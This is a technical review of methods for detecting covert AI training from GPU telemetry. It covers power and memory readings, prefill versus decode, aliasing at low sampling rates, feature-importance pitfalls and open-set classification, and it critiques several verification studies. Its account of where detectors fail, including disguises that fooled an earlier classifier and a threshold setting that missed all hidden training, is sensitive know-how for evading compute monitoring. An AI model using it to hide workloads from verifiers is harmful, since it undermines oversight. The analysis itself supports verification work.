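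For a language model, the intensity depends mainly on how many tokens (word fragments) the GPU processes together. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes, and applying it to one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Processing one token at a time therefore gives about one operation per byte, which is far below the H200's break-even point. If the GPU processes 1,000 tokens together, it fetches each weight once and uses it 1,000 times, which gives about 1,000 operations per byte. Real figures are lower because intermediate results also have to move, but processing 1,000 tokens together still puts the intensity well above the break-even point.

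Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give a simple formula for what this does to power:

P = rF + P₀

F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation, and P₀ is the remaining power, such as idle draw and cooling. The energy per operation varies with the number format, the values being multiplied, the chip's voltage and where the numbers are stored. For one older generation of chips, Kimpson and colleagues cite a range of 0.03 to 100 picojoules. The same power reading can therefore come from many low-energy operations or fewer high-energy ones.

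### What a training step looks like

In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of examples, usually many images or thousands of tokens. Because the batch is so large, arithmetic limits the speed and the GPU draws a lot of power. The software also saves intermediate results that it will need later.

The backward pass, which computes the changes to the weights, does the same kind of matrix multiplication as the forward pass, and about twice as much, so power usually stays high.

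The optimizer update then changes the weights. For each weight, the GPU fetches the current value, the computed change and often some running averages from earlier steps, but does only a few operations with them, so memory traffic should limit the speed of this phase. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* reports a brief, deep dip in power at this point and identifies the update as the most distinctive part of training. Inference has no equivalent. The dip is shorter in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of fine-tuning that updates only a small fraction of the parameters.

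GPU utilization changes little across the three phases because a kernel is running in all of them. When utilization does fall, the cause is often outside the GPU, such as a CPU that can't prepare images fast enough or a pause to save a checkpoint.

Training needs memory for gradients, the optimizer's running averages and saved activations, as well as for the weights. In NVML readings, memory use often climbs during the first few steps and then levels off, because frameworks such as PyTorch keep freed memory reserved for the next step. This hides the rise in memory use during each forward pass and the fall during each backward pass.

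### Reading a prompt and generating an answer

Language-model inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once and stores the results in a cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, rereading the weights and the cache for each one. Arithmetic therefore limits prefill unless the prompt is very short, while memory traffic usually limits decode. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes the usual result as a short period of high power followed by many steps at lower power.

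A server can raise the intensity of decode by generating answers for many users together, since each read of the weights then serves all of them. By the arithmetic above, an H200 would need to generate around 200 answers at once to reach its break-even point. The server must still read a separate cache for each user, which keeps the intensity down.

Several groups have measured the difference in power between prefill and decode. *RPU* (2026) reports that an H100 handling small batches drew 90% of its power limit in prefill and 34% in decode. In *The xPU-athalon* (2026), A100s and H100s running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model typically used 50–60% as much power in decode as in prefill. The test for *AIMeter* (2025) used an A800, with a 15-second pause between the phases to separate them clearly, and found that peak power was nearly 90 watts higher in prefill.

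Not every chip draws less power during decode than during prefill. *The xPU-athalon* found that decode used 75% of prefill power on SambaNova's accelerator and 100% on Cerebras's. On two small NVIDIA devices, a laptop RTX 3070 and a Jetson Orin NX, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found about the same average power in both phases, because moving data also takes a large share of a GPU's power. A rule that treats low power as a sign of text generation would therefore fail on some chips.

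Clock speed can move in the opposite direction from power, so a lower clock can be a sign of heavier computation. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* reports that an H200 under a 600-watt limit ran its matrix multiplications at 1.5–1.6 GHz in prefill and about 1.83 GHz in decode. The chip probably slows its clock during prefill's heavy arithmetic to stay within the limit. *AIMeter* reports the same pattern on the A800, with a lower and less stable clock in prefill.

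On a real server, the readings mix prefill and decode in proportions that depend on the service. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that long prompts raise prefill's share of the energy, while large batches raise decode's share. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generated 128 tokens per prompt, and prefill overtook decode as the main cause of delay as the prompts got longer. Readings from a service that reduces long documents to one-line summaries would therefore resemble training more of the time than readings from a chatbot that writes long answers.

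### Three times the computation, at the same power

For a model with N weights, a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token and a backward pass about 4N. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as a forward pass alone. Rahman and Tajdari call this a fundamental constraint on anyone trying to hide training, because the extra operations need energy.

The rule limits energy per token, but NVML reports power in watts. Training takes three times as much computation per token as a forward pass, but it needn't draw more power, because the GPU can spend three times as long on each token. For example, a GPU that sustains 420 trillion operations a second on a model with 7 billion weights can run forward passes on 30,000 tokens a second or train on 10,000. If the energy per operation is the same, so is the power. To apply the rule, a verifier would also need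 a trustworthy count of the tokens, which NVML doesn't provide.

Rahman and Tajdari go further and write that training uses three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. That is reasonable for prefill but can be badly wrong for decode. *RPU* puts the energy of efficient, arithmetic-limited work on an H100 at about 1 picojoule per operation, and that of low-batch inference at 10 to 1,000 times as much. At 1 picojoule per operation, training the 7-billion-weight model on one token would take 0.042 joules. Generating one token at 10 picojoules would take 0.14 joules, over three times as much. Larger inference batches would shrink this difference and could reverse it.

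Rahman and Tajdari also cite POLCA, a 2023 study of Microsoft's Azure cloud by Patel and colleagues, which found that inference uses less power than training. This finding fits the measurements above if the servers spent most of their time in decode. It doesn't follow from the threefold rule, and it may not hold for a service that mostly processes long prompts.

The same distinction matters for cumulative energy, one of the features that Rahman and Tajdari describe as hard to evade. They give no formula for it. If the classifier sums energy over a 30-second window, the total is mean power multiplied by 30 seconds, which adds no information beyond mean power. Energy summed over an entire run would be more informative, particularly alongside a record of how many tokens the operator claims to have served.

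### Why a threshold on intensity fails

Arithmetic intensity describes the calculation more directly than power does, but a rule based on it could still mistake other workloads for training. On an H100 NVL, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 settings that involved no training, and 101 of them (35%) had intensities within the range of a set of training runs.

| Kind of work | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
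| Prompt reading by GPT-2 models | 115 | Nearly matched training when using 32-bit numbers |
| Image recognition by ResNets | 95 | Entered training's range as batches grew |
| Text generation by GPT-2 models | 30 | Remained limited by memory |
| Image recognition by vision transformers | 19 | Entered the range with just one image at a time |
| Models using different number formats | 18 | Intensity changed although the task did not |
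| A ResNet running only training's forward pass | 9 | The closest equivalent to training |

The overlap makes sense because the backward pass in training adds both arithmetic (about twice that of the forward pass) and data movement, so the ratio of arithmetic to data movement may not change much.

Rahman and Tajdari chose settings likely to cause trouble, and only 30 of the 286 involved text generation, so the 35% doesn't estimate how often a threshold would raise false alarms in a data centre. They don't break the 101 down by kind of work, but if none came from text generation, the share among the other settings would be 39%. The training runs used 32-bit arithmetic and the language models were all versions of GPT-2, so the exact overlap could differ for a current model trained with smaller number formats.

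Still, the sweep is good evidence against using a fixed intensity threshold to detect training. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that a detector has to use changes in the readings over time. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, since a second static measure, such as memory used, might separate some of the overlapping cases. A detector limited to NVML couldn't apply an intensity threshold in any case, because NVML doesn't provide counts of operations or of bytes moved within the GPU. Rahman and Tajdari use mean power and mean utilization as rough substitutes.

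### Which features the classifiers used

A classifier made of decision trees can report how much each feature contributed to its decisions, a figure called feature importance. Tang and colleagues computed it for the XGBoost classifier that they trained to tell the 26 SuperCloud networks apart. They name the three highest-ranked features but give no scores:

- the covariance of GPU utilization and CPU utilization
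- the variance of GPU utilization
- the variance of power draw

The first can't be right as written, because the challenge data contain no CPU readings. They include memory utilization, which comes directly after GPU utilization in the files. Tang and colleagues may have mislabelled that column, in which case the most important feature would measure how the GPU's two utilization readings vary together. This is a guess, but it would fit the fact that networks differ in how much data they move for a given amount of computation.

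GPU utilization could vary between networks simply because a small network may finish each batch before the next one is ready, leaving the GPU idle more often than a large network does. That difference would help identify the network on this cluster, but it could change on a machine with faster processors or storage.

The "variances" were probably uncentred, so the ranking may reflect the level of power, its variation, or both. The task was to identify a network, so a feature that ranked high might be useless for separating training from inference.

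Rahman and Tajdari do not rank the 2026 detector's features by importance. They write that they kept an XGBoost model to analyse feature importance and refer readers to a chart, but the chart shows detection rates for different disguises. They do describe the features and explain why they chose them.

Rahman and Tajdari say the detector relies heavily on high memory use and power draw to separate AI from non-AI work. They also list sustained use of the tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication. But none of their nine readings measures tensor-core activity, which they class elsewhere in the paper as an extra signal that DCGM could supply. The detector could at most infer it from readings such as power.

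The second stage separates training from inference by how the readings change over time. Training repeats the same step, so its power and utilization should return to similar values at regular intervals. Inference activity depends on when requests arrive, so some features measure how often the GPU is active, how much of the time it is idle, and how frequently it switches between the two. A server with a constant queue of requests would have fewer idle periods and could be harder to tell from training.

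**Memory.** The detector measures how quickly memory use grows, how much it changes in the first 30 seconds and how long it takes to level off. Rahman and Tajdari added the last two measurements after a disguise that altered early growth fooled an earlier version. They also credit the correlation between power and memory use with helping to catch disguised training. A monitor can measure early growth only if it records the start of a job. Inference software often reserves most of the GPU's memory when it starts, so high, steady memory use is weak evidence of training.

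The readings include PCIe traffic but not traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's claim that the classifier learned to recognise particular NVLink exchanges in multi-GPU training therefore has the same problem as the claim about tensor cores. The classifier can't have observed the exchanges themselves, but it may have learned what they do to power and utilization, which would still be useful.

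Some of the signal probably comes from combinations of features, which would explain why logistic regression did worst. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that power variability is more informative when combined with growth in memory use, but they don't report testing that pair or any other.

### Why importance scores can mislead

Even a complete ranking would be hard to interpret, because many readings are correlated. Power affects temperature after a delay, and free memory falls by about as much as used memory rises.

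Suppose that used memory accounts for 20% of a random forest's decisions and power for 15%. If the data also include free memory, the trees will use the two memory readings about equally often. Each gets a score of about 10%, and power appears to be the most important reading. XGBoost may instead give nearly all the importance to one of two matching features, because once an early tree has used it, the other adds little. Which feature scores higher can depend on chance variation in the data.

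A signal with a low score may therefore still be informative, and the classifier may not need every signal with a high score. Gallo and colleagues found that two quite different sets of five readings identified supercomputer applications about equally well. Tang and colleagues mention that their seven sensors are correlated when explaining the design of a neural network, but not as a caution about the ranking.

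A more reliable method is to remove a whole group of related features, retrain the classifier and measure how much accuracy falls. To find out how much memory matters in the SuperCloud data, for example, researchers would have to drop used memory, free memory and every covariance that involves either. Neither Tang and colleagues nor Rahman and Tajdari report such a test. For a detector of training, the test would be most informative on data that included long-prompt inference. If all the inference examples were short chats, power would look more useful than it is.

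### Performance counters and their cost

GPUs also contain performance counters, which record events such as arithmetic instructions and bytes loaded from memory. Software can calculate arithmetic intensity directly from these counts. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the counters to check how large a language model is without seeing its weights.

The method works because the size of a model's layers determines how many operations and bytes its matrix multiplications need. According to the documentation for sept-usc's *Wave*, the repository containing the paper's code, the test can check a cloud company's promise that a model is at least a certain size. Software searches for a smaller model that would also explain the counter readings. If it finds one, the company may have broken its promise. To check a promised maximum size, the software searches for a larger model instead. The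 researchers used GPT-2, Llama and Qwen models for the minimum-size test and collected data on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100.

Rahman and Tajdari say *Wave* uses 24 counters to separate families of inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, but the repository's documentation mentions neither that task nor those figures. They also list the paper under a different title from the published one. The accuracy is best treated as unconfirmed. As they acknowledge, it also can't be compared with their own 98.2%, because separating kinds of inference is a different problem from detecting training.

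They also report that collecting the counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a job that normally takes one minute would take between 13 and 54 minutes. The counters are collected with NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, a tool for examining individual kernels that wasn't designed to run continuously on production machines. A verifier could reduce the overhead by profiling short samples, but would learn nothing about the time between them.

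The overhead comes from this way of reading the counters, and other ways may not have it. *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes a way to check that GPU programs run as intended, includes a design that builds the monitoring into the GPU with little effect on speed, but this would require new hardware. Existing GPUs can already report tensor-core activity. *AIMeter* recorded it on the A800 ten times a second and found that it was often low during decode. Adding this reading to the nine from NVML would give a classifier direct evidence of matrix multiplication, though it would probably be high during both prefill and training.

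## How sampling rate and observation window affect accuracy

Rahman and Tajdari read NVML once a second, and the SuperCloud logger read it about ten times a second. These figures alone don't determine how much detail a classifier gets, because three different lengths of time matter:

- The logging interval is the time between two rows in the log file. Whoever runs the logger chooses it.
- The sensor has its own timing: how often it produces a new value, and how long a stretch each value averages over. Logging faster than the sensor updates only repeats old values.
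- The observation window is how long the classifier watches before it decides.

Fast logging captures quick changes and a long window captures slow ones, so neither can fully replace the other.

### A training step at one reading a second

Suppose a GPU repeats a training step every 0.4 seconds, with high power during the forward and backward passes and lower power during the optimizer update. Its power then rises and falls 2.5 times a second, or 2.5 hertz (Hz). To record a rhythm correctly, a logger must take more than two readings per cycle, which here means more than five a second.

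When a job runs 2.5 steps per second and the GPU is sampled once per second, two and a half steps pass between readings. If one reading falls at the start of a step, the next falls in the middle of a step, and the one after that at the start again. Because of this effect, called aliasing, the log alternates between two values and appears to repeat at 0.5 Hz instead of the true 2.5 Hz.

In a log with one reading a second, a small change in step length can greatly change the false rhythm. A step of 0.45 seconds would appear to repeat every 4.5 seconds, and a step of exactly 0.5 seconds would produce a constant reading. Steps longer than two seconds don't cause this problem, but real steps can be shorter. In the recordings for *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters took 1.24 seconds to process two small batches and update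 its weights, a cycle that would seem to last about five seconds in such a log.

Aliasing distorts timing much more than levels. Unless the readings line up with the steps, they fall at many points in the cycle, so their mean and standard deviation over a minute are roughly correct.

### The studies on one scale

Computing centres often log GPU telemetry at intervals much longer than a second. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) uses four weeks of data from 208 H100s at RWTH Aachen University, recorded once a minute. The table compares this dataset with the others covered so far.

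| Data | Time between readings | Shortest cycle the log can capture |
|---|---|---|
| Stampede job records | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Philly and Blue Waters logs; Wassermann and colleagues | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Perlmutter logs | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| SuperCloud | About 0.1 seconds | About 0.2 seconds |
| Current probe on an H200 | About 0.1 microseconds | About 0.2 microseconds |

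Only SuperCloud and the probe have frequent enough readings to follow a 0.4-second step. Yet Gallo and colleagues recognised common applications on Stampede with 97% accuracy using averages over whole jobs. A classifier can do well without information about rhythm if the programs differ enough in their average use of the machine.

Averages also need few readings. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) tested this with an efficiency measure calculated from clock speed and tensor-core activity. An H100's clock speed varied between about 1,200 and 1,560 MHz during steady matrix multiplication, but about 100 readings, taken every 30 seconds for 50 minutes, were enough to estimate its efficiency of about 55% to within 0.22 percentage points.

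A centre that logs once a minute can also calculate average power instead of relying on snapshots. NVIDIA's GPUs keep a running total of the energy they have used, so dividing the increase between two readings by the time between them gives the average power over that minute. Wassermann and colleagues calculated power this way. The method does not show how power varied within the minute.

### How often the power sensor really measures

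Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the power reading on the V100 and A100 is a short average, although NVIDIA describes it as instantaneous. They also found that the sensor does not measure much of the power drawn between one average and the next.

Researchers tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs with a program that switches between high and low power at a chosen rate. By comparing the reported power with the known pattern, they worked out how often the reading updated and how much time each reading covered. They also measured some of the GPUs with an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second.

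| GPU and reading | New value every | Each value averages | Share of time measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 50% |
| A100 | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| H100, "instant" option | 100 ms | 25 ms | 25% |
| GH200, "instant" option | 100 ms | 20 ms | 20% |

The H100's default power reading is a one-second average. Yang and colleagues describe such readings as running averages of the instant values. If so, the default reading probably also misses three quarters of the activity. The GH200's instant option measures the power of the CPU in the same package as well as the GPU.

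Yang and colleagues observed aliasing on an A100 when they ran a load that switched between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds, almost in step with the sensor. The load's pattern never changed, but the reported power drifted up and down as the sensor sampled different parts of it. An RTX 3090, which averages over the full 100 milliseconds, reported a steady value halfway between high and low.

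A power log misses more of a GPU's activity when it records readings less often. The SuperCloud log has about ten power readings a second, each covering 10 milliseconds, so it reflects roughly a tenth of a V100's activity. An A100 log with one 25-millisecond reading a second reflects only 2.5%.

On the H100, the main effect is smoothing. If power followed a smooth 2.5 Hz wave with a 200-watt swing, a one-second average would shrink the swing to about 25 watts. In a log with one reading a second, the same training run could therefore seem to fluctuate strongly on an A100 and hardly at all on an H100.

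Later papers describe the same limits. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that researchers have had to run GPU programs for far longer than necessary to collect enough power readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the energy counter as its main measure because one-second averages blur short periods of text generation.

AMD's GPUs have related problems. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) tested the MI250X and MI300A with a similar switching load. The on-chip energy counter updated every few milliseconds, but the logging software could not keep up because it recorded many readings per GPU. A verifier therefore can't tell from a chip's specifications alone how much detail the log will contain.

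### Thinning the current recordings

Rahman and Tajdari leave other sampling rates to future work, so their results don't show how accuracy changes with faster or slower logging. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* tests this on recordings of electrical current. The researchers reduced the number of readings step by step and tested how well a classifier could separate training, inference and non-AI work in 930 five-second recordings.

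| Readings per second | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.77 million | 96.6% | 0.955 |
| 1.22 million | 95.8% | 0.944 |
| 153,000 | 94.9% | 0.930 |
| 76,000 | 92.1% | 0.901 |
| 38,000 | 94.6% | 0.928 |

Keeping one reading in 256 lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or about 19 more errors in 930 recordings. Accuracy was lower at 76,000 readings a second than at 38,000, which suggests that differences of about two points could be due to chance.

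The loss was small because the discarded readings contained little information. In AI workloads, frequencies above 20,000 Hz contributed about 1.5% of the signal's power during the optimizer update, and less than 0.5% during the forward pass, the backward pass and inference. Even the lowest sampling rate, 38,000 readings a second, can capture frequencies up to 19,000 Hz, so it kept nearly all of the signal.

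Slower recording might also work, because the phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz. But capturing frequencies up to 200 Hz still takes more than 400 readings a second. The test doesn't show whether logging once a second would work, since even the sparsest recordings had 38,000 readings a second.

The probe also doesn't respond to changes slower than 34 Hz, while a log with one reading a second can only capture changes slower than 0.5 Hz, so the two methods measure different parts of the GPU's activity. The probe's classifier can still detect a slow training rhythm indirectly, by tracking how the strength of the faster fluctuations changes over time.

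### How long the classifier needs to watch

Rahman and Tajdari tried nine window lengths, from five seconds to two minutes. Accuracy was 98.15% with five seconds, 98.81% with ten, and between 98.2% and 99.0% from 15 seconds up. The 30-second result had a spread of ±0.84 points, so most of these differences are too small to matter.

Five seconds were enough, even though a window that short has only about five readings. The autocorrelation features compare each reading with those taken one, two, five, ten and 20 readings earlier. Five readings are too few for the last three comparisons, and only windows longer than 20 seconds allow all of them. Slow rhythms therefore seem to add little to accuracy on this collection.

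But the five-second result may depend on more than five seconds of data, because some features describe memory growth over a run's first 30 seconds. Rahman and Tajdari don't explain how they calculated these features for shorter windows. If they used the run's first 30 seconds every time, the classifier had data from outside its window.

Short runs also limit the results for long windows. The average run lasted less than three minutes, so many runs could provide only a few two-minute windows, and the shortest could provide none. The curve therefore can't show whether observing a job for an hour would improve accuracy on workloads that change slowly.

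*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* attributes its much shorter detection windows to the probe's speed. Its windows were five seconds long, compared with 15 to 60 seconds in the NVML study. However, five-second windows also worked well across the whole NVML collection. The paper's comparison concerned particular ways of disguising a workload, and a faster sensor may still have an advantage against those.

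### The start of a job and the whole job

On the SuperCloud data, Tang and colleagues' best forest model was about 11 percentage points less accurate on the first minute of a run than on the middle minute, perhaps because of data loading. Before the first training step, a program has to start its software framework, read data from disk and copy the network to the GPU. During this time the GPU is mostly idle and behaves much the same whichever network the program will train. Temperature readings are also less useful early on, because they lag behind the GPU's workload and partly reflect what it was doing before the job.

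Weiss and colleagues found further evidence for this. When they used only the start of each series, accuracy depended heavily on whether they took 100 readings (about ten seconds) or 1,000 (about 100 seconds). For the middle of the run, the number of readings made little difference. One would expect this if the first ten seconds are mostly loading and the next 90 include some training. Two methods for scientific programs avoid the problem by skipping the start: Taxonomist drops the first 40 seconds, and the two-minute fingerprint drops the first 60.

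For separating training from inference, the start may be more useful, because it includes the early growth in memory use.

Summaries of the whole run did best, even though they are very coarse. Dividing a one-hour job into 100 pieces gives one average every 36 seconds, which is far too infrequent to follow individual training steps but does capture slower events, such as pauses between passes through the data. Covering the whole run seems to have mattered more than fine detail, although leakage may explain some of the gain.

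However, software can't divide a run into 100 equal pieces until the run ends. A centre could summarise the run so far, but each piece would then cover a different part of the job than it did in the training data.

### Why one reading a second can be enough

Training and inference differ in how much memory they use, how steadily they keep the GPU busy and how often it sits idle. These differences last for seconds or minutes, so one reading a second can capture them without following individual training steps.

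The results across GPU types support this explanation. One-second averaging should flatten most of the fluctuation within short steps on an H100 but not on an A100. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier still reached 100% on each of the two A100 types and two H100 types when that type was left out of its training data, so it probably doesn't depend much on this fluctuation.

Naming the network being trained is harder than detecting training, because the broad differences between training and inference don't help. Step duration might separate two sizes of U-Net, for example, but slow logging can hide it. At one reading a second, steps of 0.29, 0.40 and 0.67 seconds all appear to repeat about every two seconds. A classifier may need to tell these steps apart to name the network, though a detector that only has to recognise training does not.

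Slow logging might still be enough to classify the SuperCloud networks. Tang and colleagues got their best result from features that ignore the order of the readings, and neighbouring readings in their data are often nearly identical. Keeping one row in ten might therefore change those features very little. Researchers could check this by thinning the SuperCloud logs, retraining the forest and testing it on separate jobs. To imitate an H100, they would need to average the power readings over each second instead of keeping a single reading.

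## Workloads that are not on the training list

A classifier trained on the SuperCloud challenge data will label even a weather model as one of 26 neural networks, because those are its only labels.

Each tree in a random forest predicts a label from the training data. If 90 of 250 trees predict VGG16 and fewer predict each of the other networks, the forest's output is VGG16, even though most of the trees predict other networks. A neural network usually computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for a workload outside those classes.

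The classifier's accuracy doesn't measure how it handles workloads outside the training list, since all the test windows come from the same 26 networks as the training windows. If those networks made up 10% of a centre's jobs, a classifier that recognised 93% of them would label 9.3% of all jobs correctly, and its published accuracy would still be 93%. Tang and colleagues write that classification helps centres understand "unknown workloads", but their challenge only tests classifiers on networks from the training list.

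A detector with only two classes, "training" and "not training", can correctly label a weather model "not training", but it has to learn what that class looks like from examples. Rahman and Tajdari's examples came from 40 inference programs and either 16 or 19 non-AI programs, depending on which of their counts is correct. The figures that Weakley and colleagues collected at Indiana University imply about 300 non-AI applications on two clusters.

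### What runs on a production machine

The month of Perlmutter logs in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* shows how much of a centre's work such a list could miss. The study covers 75,703 jobs from March 2025 on A100 GPUs. The researchers had already removed staff jobs, jobs shorter than three minutes and jobs that kept their GPUs busy less than 1% of the time. They then checked which of the GPU's arithmetic units each job used:

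| Units in use | Jobs | Share of jobs | Mean GPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit only | 33,675 | 44% | 36% |
| 64-bit and tensor cores | 13,721 | 18% | 50% |
| 32-bit only | 4,485 | 6% | 34% |
| Tensor cores only | 4,463 | 6% | 20% |
| 32-bit and tensor cores | 2,694 | 4% | 46% |

People usually train neural networks with 32-bit or shorter numbers, so the 44% of jobs that used only 64-bit arithmetic are probably not AI training. Some of the jobs that used tensor cores may not be AI either, because an A100's tensor cores can also multiply 64-bit numbers.

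The researchers classified the jobs by whether memory or arithmetic limited their speed. For each reading, they estimated arithmetic intensity from each unit's activity and maximum speed, then compared it with the GPU's break-even point between the two limits. Each job got the label that fitted most of its readings. By this method, 81% of jobs were limited by memory and 19% by arithmetic.

This scheme has no "unknown" class and doesn't need one, because every possible job falls on one side of the line or the other. But the label doesn't identify the program. The headline figures also use 64-bit arithmetic only, so a training run that did none would count as limited by memory however hard its tensor cores worked. (The researchers found similar proportions when they used the other units.)

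Some of the telemetry a classifier would receive on Perlmutter comes from idle GPUs. Jobs there get all four GPUs in a node even if they need only one, and 12% of four-GPU jobs (about 7,700) never used three of them. Those jobs produced about 23,000 series from idle GPUs, and a 26-way classifier would label each one as a neural network.

### Refusing to answer below a confidence threshold

The simplest remedy, which both the Stampede study and Taxonomist used, is to replace the classifier's answer with "unknown" when its confidence is too low. This works when the classifier's votes for an unfamiliar program are split among several known ones.

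A forest's confidence measures how far its trees agree, and they can agree completely about a program unlike anything in the training data. Suppose a detector learned from inference jobs drawing 100–200 watts and training jobs drawing 400–500. Its trees will separate the two with thresholds between 200 and 400 watts. A simulation drawing 650 watts is above all of these thresholds, so every tree classifies it as "training" and the confidence is 100%.

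The alarm threshold can also end up too low. For a classifier of GPU current, Kimpson set the threshold at the score that only 5% of windows from recordings of permitted work would exceed. But 98.8% of those windows scored exactly zero, so the threshold was zero. Any window classified as AI work then raised an alarm if even one of 500 trees voted for training. Small changes in permitted work could easily produce one such vote.

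### Measuring distance from known groups

Another remedy is to measure a job's distance from each known class and call it unknown if it is far from all of them. Karimi, Sattar and colleagues (2024) built such a system for Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and described it in *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads*.

They had power readings from every node for the whole of 2021, taken once a second, but no labels for the jobs. They therefore made their own classes from about 200,000 jobs:

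1. They averaged the power over ten-second intervals and over all of a job's nodes, so that jobs of different sizes were comparable.
2. They divided each job into four equal parts and computed 186 features. Most of these count how often power rose or fell by a given amount, such as 100–200 watts, relative to the job's length.
3. They compressed the 186 features to ten numbers with a neural network, and checked that another network could approximately rebuild the originals from them.
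4. They used a clustering algorithm called DBSCAN, which puts jobs in the same group if they lie in the same dense region and leaves isolated jobs ungrouped.
5. They looked at the groups and kept those that had at least 50 jobs and a consistent pattern.

The remaining 119 classes contain about 60,000 jobs. Each class is a typical shape of power use, such as high and steady or low with regular spikes, rather than an application, so unrelated programs can belong to the same class.

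Karimi and colleagues then trained a neural network that turns each job into a point. Training pulls jobs of the same class towards a common centre and away from the other centres. The system assigns a new job to the class with the nearest centre, or returns "unknown" if the distance to that centre exceeds a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 2 and the only two centres are at distances of 8 and 14, the system returns "unknown", even though a classifier that only compared the two distances could be almost certain of the nearer class.

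To test it, they treated some of the 119 classes as known and the rest as unknown. Accuracy was 93% with 17 known classes and 87% with 111. An ordinary classifier that had to name one of all 119 classes reached 86%. A harder test used the early months of the year for training and later months for testing:

| Months of training data | Known classes (average) | Known patterns, next month | Known patterns, next three months | New patterns, next month | New patterns, next three months |
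|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 71% | 66% | 91% | 90% |
| 3 | 80 | 81% | 66% | 86% | 85% |
| 6 | 96 | 82% | 64% | 89% | 89% |
| 9 | 96 | 92% | 49% | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 118 | 58% | not tested | 85% | not tested |

*Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads* (2024), a conference paper on the same work, reports over 85% accuracy on unknown jobs, which roughly matches the last two columns. Karimi and colleagues describe accuracy on future data as high for both kinds of job, which is fair for the new patterns but generous for the known ones, where accuracy three months ahead was between 49% and 66%. The 49% and 58% figures each come from a single trial, because only one stretch of 2021 was left to test on, so they could be unusually low by chance. Still, new shapes kept appearing all year, and a list of classes made in January would have been badly out of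 date by summer.

The accuracy figures also leave out the most difficult jobs, the 70% (about 140,000 of 200,000) that didn't fit into any of the 119 classes. The "unknown" jobs in the test all came from large, tidy groups that the researchers had temporarily removed. A system in real use would also have to handle the unclassified jobs, some of which may lie between groups, where a distance threshold is least reliable. Nobody knew which programs had run, so an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the clustering.

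Karimi and colleagues found that accuracy was poor when the threshold was very small, because the system rejected familiar jobs, and fell again when the threshold was large, because it accepted unfamiliar ones. Finding the best value requires examples of unknown jobs, and future unknown jobs may differ from those examples.

Distance from known jobs also fails to identify a new program when it resembles an old one in the features the system uses. On Summit, ten-second averages can't show individual training steps, so a training run and a simulation could have similar features if both kept power high and steady.

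A computing centre can tolerate this. Karimi and colleagues propose reclustering the unknown jobs every three or four months and having a staff member decide whether any new group should have its own class.

### Modelling only the permitted work

A verifier may only need to know whether the operator was allowed to run an unfamiliar program, not what the program is. In that case, the model needs only examples of permitted work, and it flags whatever looks different. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with an isolation forest. This algorithm splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each window of telemetry from the others, with unusual windows taking fewer splits.

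The method depends on a complete list of workloads. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples, the model flagged every window of it, which is at least easy to notice. A worse failure occurred when recordings of an idle GPU helped to set the alarm threshold but weren't among the examples that the model learned from. Idle windows then looked very unusual, which raised the threshold so much that the monitor missed all the hidden training. It also gave no false alarms, so nothing suggested a problem.

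An alarm from such a model also means only that the work is undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. That is correct if users may run only what they declared, but the monitor would be useless on a research machine, where users may run any scientific program.

Researchers in network security had the same difficulty earlier. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why machine learning had done so well at tasks such as recommending products and so poorly at spotting intruders on working networks. One reason they gave was that these methods are good at finding things similar to their training examples, whereas an intrusion detector has to recognise things that weren't in them. Normal network traffic is also extremely varied, so unusual traffic is often harmless. Errors are more serious than in product recommendation,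 because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm.

All of this applies to a supercomputer with hundreds of applications. Kimpson, who cites the paper, suggests that an agreement could avoid the problem by requiring operators to declare every workload. Any undeclared workload would then count as an anomaly. This seems practical for a data centre that serves a few models, but much less so for a university.

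### Ten training jobs among a thousand

The rarer training is, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose a centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are training, and classifies one window from each. With Rahman and Tajdari's recall of 98.9%, the detector flags 10 × 0.989 = 9.9 of the training jobs. With their false-positive rate of 3.06%, it also flags 990 × 0.0306 = 30.3 of the other jobs, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false.

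| Training jobs per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 494.5 | 15.3 | 97% |
| 100 | 98.9 | 27.5 | 78% |
| 30 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 30.3 | 25% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 30.6 | 3% |

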